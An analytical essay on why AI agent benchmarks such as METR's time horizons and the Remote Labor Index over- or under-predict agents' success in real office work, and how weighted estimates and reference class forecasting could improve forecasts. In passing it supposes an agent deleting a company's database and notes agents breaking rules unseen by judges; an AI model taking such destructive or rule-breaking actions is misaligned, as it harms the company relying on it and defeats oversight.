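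We can convert the messiness slope into a rough delay of this kind. On a METR curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, success falls from 50% to 42% when a task becomes about one and a half times as long, which is about the effect of one messiness point. Three points have about the same effect as tripling the length. With horizons doubling every 218 days, agents would then reach a given level of performance about a year later on tasks three points messier than METR's average.

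That estimate assumes that progress stays equally fast on messy work, which METR's data only partly support. The tasks in the "messier" group were messy only compared with the rest of a tidy set, and the comparison ends in May 2025, so progress could still be slower on work that would score 12. Naam argues from companies' internal data that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing, which would mean that progress is slower on real work.

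The mix of tasks also affects the measured horizons. METR's larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. With so few long tasks, the result depends on how messy those tasks are. METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its horizons, and this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are still improving quickly at work that a program can check, so these results suggest that at least some messy features still hold them back. But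 both tasks test judgement more than search, so a better selection of files would probably not have helped much.

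## How well do benchmark scores predict results in real work?

Benchmark scores are fairly good evidence that agents are improving, but a poor guide to how much of a company's work an agent will finish without help. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model with that horizon should complete about 80% of tasks that take a person five or six hours. But in October, agents at OpenAI completed only 35% of researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

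Interruptions and clutter may cause some of that gap, but OpenAI's published figures don't show how much.

### What to compare a score with

People check benchmarks against real work in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison | Example | What it can show about interruptions and mess |
|---|---|---|
| With a more realistic benchmark | Freelance projects | The effect of adding them, but only if the tasks are otherwise the same |
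| With productivity | Developers working with and without AI | Whether AI saves time despite them, but not which problem cost the most time |
| With deployment records | A company's logs of its agents' work | How often agents succeed among them, on jobs that people chose to give to agents |

Testers could add an outdated file to the benchmark version of the quarterly sales summary and see how many more runs fail. They could time the office staff with and without an agent, including the time spent checking its totals. Or they could count how many of the agent's past summaries were right, though that number might be high only because the manager gave the harder quarters to a person.

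### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a more realistic benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), with 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The test goes like this:

1. The agent receives the written brief and the files that go with it.
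2. It produces the finished work, such as a video or a floor plan.
3. People compare this with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

The score is the share of projects that pass. Human judges can catch violations of side conditions that nobody listed, such as a squashed logo or a file that won't open. But they see only the finished work, so an agent could break a rule while working and still pass.

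The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of the same name in November 2026.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 69.9% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 62.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

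Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have similar computer-use scores, but Fable 5.2 did acceptable freelance work almost twice as often. GPT-6 Astra came within five points of Fable 5.2 on programming but completed half as many freelance projects. So a buyer can't predict results in real work by subtracting a standard amount from a benchmark score.

The differences probably have more to do with the skills required than with messy working conditions. Many of the freelance projects involve sound, images or 3D models, which a programming test doesn't cover. An AI model that learned to make better animations would score much higher on the index without getting better at handling a change of plan.

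The gap between benchmark scores and paid work has narrowed since October 2025, when the 2.5% reasonably suggested that agents could pass tests but not do paid work. Anyone who assumed the gap was fixed would have badly underestimated agents a year later. The best model's work still falls short on about 59% of projects.

The rise is weak evidence of how agents handle interruptions, because the index has none. The brief is complete and the files are collected before the agent starts. The index also leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. A real client might reject the first colour scheme, send a new logo halfway through, or forget to mention that the video has to work without sound. An agent that scores 41% on complete briefs could do much worse with such a client. It could also do better, because a client who rejects a first draft usually lets the freelancer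 revise it, and the index marks only one submission.

### A trial with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up real work. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer on average with AI.

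After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had just done the work, so the biased memory that Roy and colleagues described seems a more likely explanation than a failure to consult past cases.

METR also asked outsiders for forecasts. Economists expected a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers. In Buehler and colleagues' tutorial study, observers were more pessimistic than the participants. Optimism about one's own plans therefore can't fully explain the developers' mistake, since the outsiders made a bigger one. Developers and outsiders may all have relied too much on how impressive the tools looked in demonstrations and benchmarks, although the trial didn't test that.

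The developers worked in large, established projects, and METR listed the projects' size and many unwritten conventions among the likely causes of the slowdown. That fits the idea that benchmarks leave out what makes real work hard. But all the tasks, with or without AI, came from such projects, so the trial can't show how much faster the same developers would have been in a tidy one.

The tools in the trial are almost two years old, and the result says very little about current agents.

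### Why newer productivity figures are hard to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, even for some of their tasks. The first trial had mostly avoided this problem. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data are unreliable and probably understate the speed-up, because the developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others.

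Even the working time became hard to measure. If a developer spends an hour moving between one agent on a repair, a second on a new feature and a third on documentation, it isn't obvious how many minutes each task took. Some developers also told METR that they now chose tasks that suit AI.

A speed-up can be misleading when people choose different tasks because they have an agent. Suppose a developer uses an agent to write a small program in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the developer would never have written it by hand, the agent hasn't saved nine hours, and the program may be worth only a few minutes of the developer's time. METR distinguishes between speed-ups on old tasks, speed-ups on new tasks and gains in the value of the work, and notes that these can differ a lot.

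In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is that large. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down, so self-reports are weak evidence unless people have become much better at judging how AI affects their work.

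METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving every participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making it 1.8 times as fast.

This is good evidence that a better model can save a person time on a well-defined task. But the test was essentially a clean run with a person included, because the task was fixed, its result was measurable, and only active human time counted. It doesn't show whether Fable 5's lead would grow or shrink in a day full of meetings and half-finished jobs.

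METR's study of Anthropic has a similar limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Because the study measures progress largely through benchmark scores, we can't use it to test how well those scores predict other work.

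### More code, but not many more releases

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

It is tempting to conclude that most of the extra code was bad, but agents that never made a mistake could produce the same gap. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, while design, review, testing and approval take the other 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, a release takes this share of its former time:

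0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

The team can then make about 1.3 times as many releases (1 ÷ 0.77), which accounts for the 30% increase without any faulty code.

Suppose instead that coding was the only thing holding releases back. Then 180% more activity should have led to 180% more releases. Releases rose by only a sixth of that, so most of the extra activity would have been wasted, perhaps on code that didn't work or that nobody needed.

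The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but we can't work out where from the totals. Poor work by agents may also show up as a delay in somebody else's job. For example, a repair that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge, like the ones in METR's *Research Update* (2025), counts as coding activity when the agent submits it and as review time when a person fixes it. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare the time people spent correcting agents' code with the time they used to spend correcting each other's.

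The 180% is also the top of a range, so comparing it with the 30% may exaggerate the gap. Downloads depend on whether people want the software, which has little to do with how reliably an agent writes it.

### What does a 27-hour horizon predict?

Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

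If the 80% horizon is still between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours completes 80% of tasks that take a person between 4.5 and seven hours. Some work needs much higher reliability. Epoch AI estimated that moving from 50% to 99% success shortens the horizon about a hundredfold, which would reduce 27 hours to 16 minutes. There is too little data at such high success rates to trust that figure, but it shows how little assurance a 50% horizon gives someone who can't check the work.

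The human completion times add further uncertainty, though much more to the length of each horizon than to the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for differences between the people it timed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's timed workers were systematically fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

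The kind of task matters even more. Epoch AI notes that the same method, applied to chess, would have credited computers of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days. Those computers couldn't write a letter. METR's tasks are far closer to office work than chess is, but most are software problems that don't depend on outside knowledge. An agent that can write a polite email in seconds may still be unable to answer a particular one because it doesn't know what two colleagues agreed in the corridor.

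Agents are weaker when a task needs judgement and gives little feedback. An agent trying to speed up a program can run it after every change to see whether it got faster, but an agent choosing a research direction may have to wait months to find out whether it chose well.

METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI models designed to evaluate AI systems. But Newsroom America adds that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. So models are improving at judgement too, though Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

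### Records from inside OpenAI

Companies have recently begun to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks their own employees give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

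OpenAI published newer figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Results also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. A single success rate for the company would hide that difference and would change if researchers gave agents a different mix of tasks.

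The 35% is far below the 80% that a 27-hour horizon suggests for tasks of this length. Could the complications that benchmarks leave out explain the difference? In the experiments described earlier, faulty inputs cost agents about 22% of their score, switching between unfinished jobs 25%, and searching through a company's files 11%. If every job at OpenAI had all of these problems and the losses multiplied, the success rate would be:

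0.80 × 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.42

That is close to 35%, but it assumes unusually bad conditions on every job. If only some jobs had these problems, they would explain much less of the gap.

Other differences could explain the rest. OpenAI's agents in October may have been less capable than the model with the 27-hour horizon, and researchers may have given them harder tasks than METR's. The two sets of human completion times may also not be comparable. Transformer cites METR's finding that developers who maintained a project completed its tasks five to 18 times faster than the outside contractors METR timed. A task that METR would rate at ten hours might take an OpenAI employee one or two.

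This matters for the largest estimate of the gap. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from a general index of model ability. If OpenAI's times are for people who know the project and METR's are for outsiders, that difference alone could account for a factor of five to 18. The remaining gap with OpenAI would be 1.8-fold to 6.6-fold, which is still large but no longer suggests that benchmarks measure something unrelated to work.

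Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the success rates in the table suggest that the horizon grew at close to METR's rate between March and October. If the curve is as steep as METR's, the horizon doubled every four months on the shorter tasks and every 3.3 months on the longer ones, compared with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

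Both could be true. Naam looks at 80% success, and an agent can get much better at jobs it used to fail without becoming dependable at any of them. The periods also differ, and researchers gave agents more complex work as the year went on. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt that benchmark progress has stopped carrying over to real work.

### Can the records isolate interruptions?

OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months, so the success rate without help was less than half of the overall rate. In a hypothetical example, if agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks and people intervened in 33 of those successes, the overall success rate would be 60% and the unaided rate 27%. A company that planned to leave its agents unattended would need the unaided rate.

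OpenAI's figures combine different kinds of intervention. A researcher may correct the agent's mistake, answer its question, or change the request because of a new result. The first two help the agent, while the last is an interruption that could make it fail.

None of the deployment records described here separates out interrupted tasks or cluttered projects, so we can't use them to estimate how much interruptions and clutter lower success at work.

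Splitting the records into interrupted and uninterrupted runs would not be enough to show whether interruptions cause failures. People tend to step in when an agent is struggling, so interrupted runs would fail more often even if the interruptions did no harm. Long, vague jobs also attract more messages than short, clear ones. A company would have to compare similar jobs, some of which were interrupted for reasons unrelated to how the agent was doing.

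### When benchmarks make agents look worse

Benchmarks can also have errors that lower scores. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because of known errors. If those errors caused correct answers to all 24 tasks to be marked wrong, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set, and a company relying on that score would greatly underestimate how well the agent would serve its customers.

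Weak scaffolds can also lower benchmark scores. In Chang and colleagues' test of task switching, two models recovered almost all of their losses once the scaffold kept better track of each job. A company that builds good software around a model may get better results than a benchmark with a basic scaffold suggests.

Ignoring people's failed attempts also lowers METR's horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaked answers, however, raise the measured horizons. Transformer's article estimates that about a third of the METR tasks it could check came from groups with public solutions, which models may have memorised.

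The largest difference between benchmark scores and results at work may come from how people choose jobs for an agent. A benchmark gives the agent every task in the set, while employees soon learn which jobs to do themselves. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of routine jobs and 30% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 60%. If an office gives it only routine jobs, it succeeds 90% of the time, so the benchmark understates its success rate in that office by 30 percentage points.

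But the 90% would be a bad forecast for the jobs the office kept back. If a manager saw that record and handed over the unusual jobs too, the agent would fail at 70% of them. A deployment record comes from real work, but like a benchmark score, it can mislead when the next job is unlike the ones in the record.

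## Which changes to evaluation would correct the error?

Benchmark scores would be better forecasts if testers measured success separately under each condition agents face at work and weighted each result by how common that condition is. Companies would then need to check those forecasts against records of similar jobs, but few such records are public. Simply making tests harder could make scores too low instead of too high.

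### What corrects human forecasts

Imagining the worst did little to change people's predictions in Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiments. Records of past projects have worked better. Reference class forecasting, the method Flyvbjerg recommends for large projects, has three steps:

1. Find a group of finished projects that resemble the new one. This group is the reference class.
2. Work out how their results varied, for example how far each went over budget.
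3. Compare the new project with that record and adjust its budget to give an acceptable chance of staying within it.

According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), this moves the planners' best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range of outcomes they allow for.

In 2004, consultants applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The plan allowed £320 million, including a margin of £64 million. Based on past projects, the consultants estimated that the city would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The trams opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes a final check, asking whether the project is riskier than the rest of its class. The consultants had warned that their figures were probably too low because the plan was still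 at an early stage.

The UK made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% on 39 transport projects approved after that, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 large public projects. The two groups aren't fully comparable because the earlier study wasn't limited to transport. Park also counted only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst.

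A comparison with the US supports the same conclusion. The UK set budgets that should have covered 50% of projects, and they covered 62%. The US, which relied on simulations, aimed to cover 70% and covered 53%. The UK result could be luck, since it comes from only 39 projects, but the US shortfall is too large to be luck.

The method corrected the average far better than individual forecasts. The UK projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The same was largely true when Buehler and colleagues' students used their past habits to predict a finish date.

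*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results for the method, with some failures. In one large Danish public project, it didn't make the estimates more accurate. Sponsors can also get around it by submitting a lower first estimate when they expect officials to raise it. In a study of hydropower projects, the method prevented some loss-making dams but also led to the rejection of some worthwhile ones. Similarly, a company that underestimates its agent will keep paying people for work the agent could do.

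### A record of agents' work

The equivalent for agents would be to predict reliability from the logged outcomes of similar jobs. Before assigning an agent the next sales summary, a company would look up how often agents had got similar reports right in its own office.

The log has to include the jobs that went well. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show why with road tests of self-driving cars in California. Over two years, Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so their rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593. For agents, hours of work or tool calls made could replace miles. Pan and colleagues report that no repository yet records both agents' failures in real use and how much the agents were used.

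Choosing the class is difficult too. Suppose the office has logged 2,000 agent jobs, and eight of them were quarterly sales summaries. If six of the eight were right, the true success rate for these summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Using all 2,000 jobs would give a precise figure, but the other jobs may have little in common with a sales summary. A class such as "reports that combine several spreadsheets" might be a reasonable compromise.

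Agents also change much faster than bridges or tram lines. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system may no longer apply after its model, prompts or tools change, so a company that adopts a new model every few months will have few relevant records.

Evaluators could get around this by recording how wrong past forecasts were, as planners do when they record overruns instead of costs. If a company's last three models scored 70%, 75% and 80% on a benchmark and succeeded at 56%, 60% and 64% of its jobs, each model's success rate at work was four fifths of its score. The company might then expect 68% from a new model that scores 85%. Real ratios would vary more, as the scores on freelance projects suggest.

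*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes that the outside view, which bases forecasts on similar past cases, may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent. For example, even a good company log will contain no sign that an agent could delete the company's database until an agent has done it.

### The weighted estimate

A company with too few records can build a forecast from test results instead, by extending the earlier formula for success at work to several kinds of complication:

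expected success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is the share of work sessions under a given condition, and s is the agent's success rate under that condition. The shares must add up to 100%, so a session with two problems needs its own category. The next table uses invented values and, for simplicity, assumes each session has at most one problem.

| Condition | Share of sessions | Success rate | Contribution to expected success | Points lost compared with clean sessions |
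|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 85% | 51.0 points | 0 |
| Missing details | 25% | 60% | 15.0 points | 6.25 |
| Interrupted | 10% | 55% | 5.5 points | 3.0 |
| Outdated data | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points | 2.75 |
| All sessions | 100% | | 73.0 points | 12.0 |

The agent would succeed in 73% of sessions, 12 points below its clean score of 85%. Outdated data does the most harm when it occurs, but missing details cause just over half of the total loss because they are so common. This company would gain more by getting managers to write fuller requests than by tidying its shared drive.

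Software testers have long made estimates of this kind. They use an operational profile, which lists the ways people use a program and the probability of each. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) traces a version of the idea to the reliability engineer Musa. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) multiplies the probability of each kind of use by 1 ÷ (2 + t), the standard estimate of the chance of failure after t tests with no failures. After eight passes the estimate is 10%, so a condition that testers have tried only a few times never counts as perfectly safe.

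### Where the weights come from

*Monitoring Informed Testing for IoT* (2018) explains that developers can produce an operational profile automatically from event logs. For an agent, a company could draw 200 past sessions at random and have two people sort them by condition. If ten involved outdated data, the estimated share would be 5%, though the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 9%.

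Reviewers would probably miss some silent faults unless they also checked the agent's sources. The shares also change over time, for instance when employees learn to write clearer requests or start giving a better agent harder jobs. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) warns that the exact profile is hard or impossible to know before release, and that a testing plan designed for the wrong profile can perform badly.

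Invented weights give false precision. If 80% of sessions were clean and the other shares shrank in proportion, the estimate above would be 79%. If only 40% were clean, it would be 67%. Someone who guessed the weights and reported 73% would have no good reason to prefer that figure to the other two. Running thousands of simulations wouldn't help, and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) makes this point about simulated building costs, which are given as a range but still rest on an inside view.

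Rough weights are sometimes enough to choose between agents. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 80% of clean sessions, 70% with missing details, 65% when interrupted and 50% with outdated data. If the relative frequencies of the three problems stay the same, the first agent is better only if more than about 69% of sessions are clean. A company that knows its own share of clean sessions is closer to half can choose the second agent without a more precise measurement.

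Benchmark publishers can't know what mix of conditions each buyer will face, so they would help buyers more by publishing the success rate under each condition than by combining the rates into one number.

### Five ways to change the tests

| Change | What it can detect | Main cost | Effect on comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Inconsistency on the same task | Computing | Better, because luck matters less |
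| Paired perturbations | The effect of a chosen fault or interruption | At least twice as many runs, plus writing and checking the changes | Good if every agent gets the same changes |
| Environments that exist before the task | Failure to find the right information | Experts' time and access to realistic records | Good within one environment, poor between different ones |
| Review of the whole result | Broken side conditions and careless work | Reviewers' time | Weaker, because reviewers disagree |
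| Trials in live use | Problems nobody planned for, and how common they are | Staff time and the risk of real damage | Poor, unless the company assigns jobs at random |

Repeated runs are the easiest change to make. A run in Kapoor and colleagues' study cost just under $2 on average, so running 100 tasks four times each would cost about $800. Adding four perturbed versions of every task, each also run four times, would raise the total to about $4,000, not counting the cost of writing and checking the new versions.

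Realistic environments and full reviews cost more because they take people's time. WorkWorlds cost about $18,000 for eight tasks. Reviewers also apply different standards, which makes scores from different reviews hard to compare. METR partly addressed this by having maintainers judge human repairs alongside the agents' work, without knowing which was which.

Of the five, only live trials can measure how often problems occur, so they are the natural source of weights. They can also show whether a weighted estimate was right. But they are a slow and risky way to find rare disasters. If an agent destroys something important in one job out of 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

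For such cases, Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failure is most likely or most serious, as an engineer might run a machine unusually hot. Such a test doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, but it can reveal a weakness before a customer encounters it. Pan and colleagues also suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This separates a misspelt heading from a deleted database, which a success rate counts as one failure each.

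### Is a harder test a better one?

Testers can deliberately add noise, such as vague requests or failing tools, but it may not resemble the problems agents meet in real work. Wang and colleagues, for example, tuned the noise in AgentNoiseBench to make a strong model fail. This helps find weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how much performance drops on average.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 22 kinds of disturbance to a reported software fault or a published study. In one reported case, a user's typing error ended up in the name of a tool the agent tried to call, and the program crashed. Such a report shows that a problem has happened, but not how often. The benchmark's tests of timeouts and similar errors make the first tool call fail in every task, a far higher failure rate than most offices would see.

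A lower score isn't necessarily a more accurate forecast. If testers left details out of every session in the table, the agent would score 60%, which is further from its real 73% than the clean score was. Errors in a benchmark can also make it harder without making it more like real work, as the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench did. A better check is whether the new test predicts agents' success in real jobs more accurately than the old one, and in particular whether it ranks the agents correctly.

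### Training agents on the noise

Developers can also train agents on the disturbances used in a test. This is an improvement if the agents then handle disturbances better in actual use, but it could raise their scores while leaving them just as fragile outside the test.

In *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues trained two Qwen models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Up to half of the attempts contained noise, such as a vague user or a tool that returned an error. Training began without noise, and the researchers added more once the model did almost as well with it as without it. They compared these models with ones trained the same way on clean tasks only. The next table shows the scores averaged over six kinds of customer service work.

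| Model | Training | Clean tests | Noisy tests | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean tasks | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean and noisy tasks | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean tasks | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean and noisy tasks | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Training without noise made both models more capable, but the share of their performance that they lost to noise stayed almost unchanged. Training with noise reduced that share by about two fifths and also improved results on clean tasks, though only by one or two points.

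In one test, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The model trained with noise returned both items. The untrained model found both orders but, after running into tool errors, recommended desk lamps instead of processing the return. In 78% of the 23 shop tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained one gathered the right information but didn't take the final action.

The study barely tests whether the gains carry over to new kinds of noise. Its noisy tests came from AgentNoiseBench, which several of the same researchers helped to build, and most of the noise in it is of the kinds used in training. Chen and colleagues also write in the main text that AI models generated the training tasks, but in the appendix that the tasks came from the two benchmarks used for testing. If the appendix is right, the models may have been trained on the test tasks. The comparison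 between clean and noisy training would still be fair, but the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' study, also from May 2026, did test a model on a kind of error left out of its training. They trained a small model on typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, then tested it on timeouts and other errors that occur while a tool is running. The training closed about 27% of the gap those errors had caused, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same. But *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that the error always occurred on the first call. An agent could do well just by retrying more often, which wouldn't help with an outdated file.

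Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, give a better idea of how far such training carries over. They trained a Qwen model on worked examples, 30% of which contained disturbances. One test reversed the order in which the agent had to use its tools, a change that was not among the training disturbances. This reversal lowered the model's score by 28 points after clean training and by about ten after training with disturbances.

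However, training on one kind of disturbance often did little for another. When the disturbed examples covered only unexpected replies from tools, such as a message to use a different tool, the model handled those replies well but refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. When the disturbed examples were all impossible tasks, it refused 99.2% of such tasks but still lost 36.5 points when a tool returned a message to use a different one.

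More noise didn't always help. Lv and colleagues got worse results when they raised the share of disturbed examples from 30% to 40%. Chen and colleagues' smaller model scored 13% on noisy food delivery tasks when every training attempt contained noise, compared with 16% after clean training and 21.5% with their usual mixture. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a model learned more slowly and less steadily when 10% of tool calls failed during training.

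All of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, so the gains for leading agents could be larger or smaller. Still, the results suggest that a good score on published kinds of disturbance is weak evidence of how an agent will handle other kinds. Testers can guard against this by keeping some kinds secret, reporting results on those separately, and replacing them once developers have seen them.
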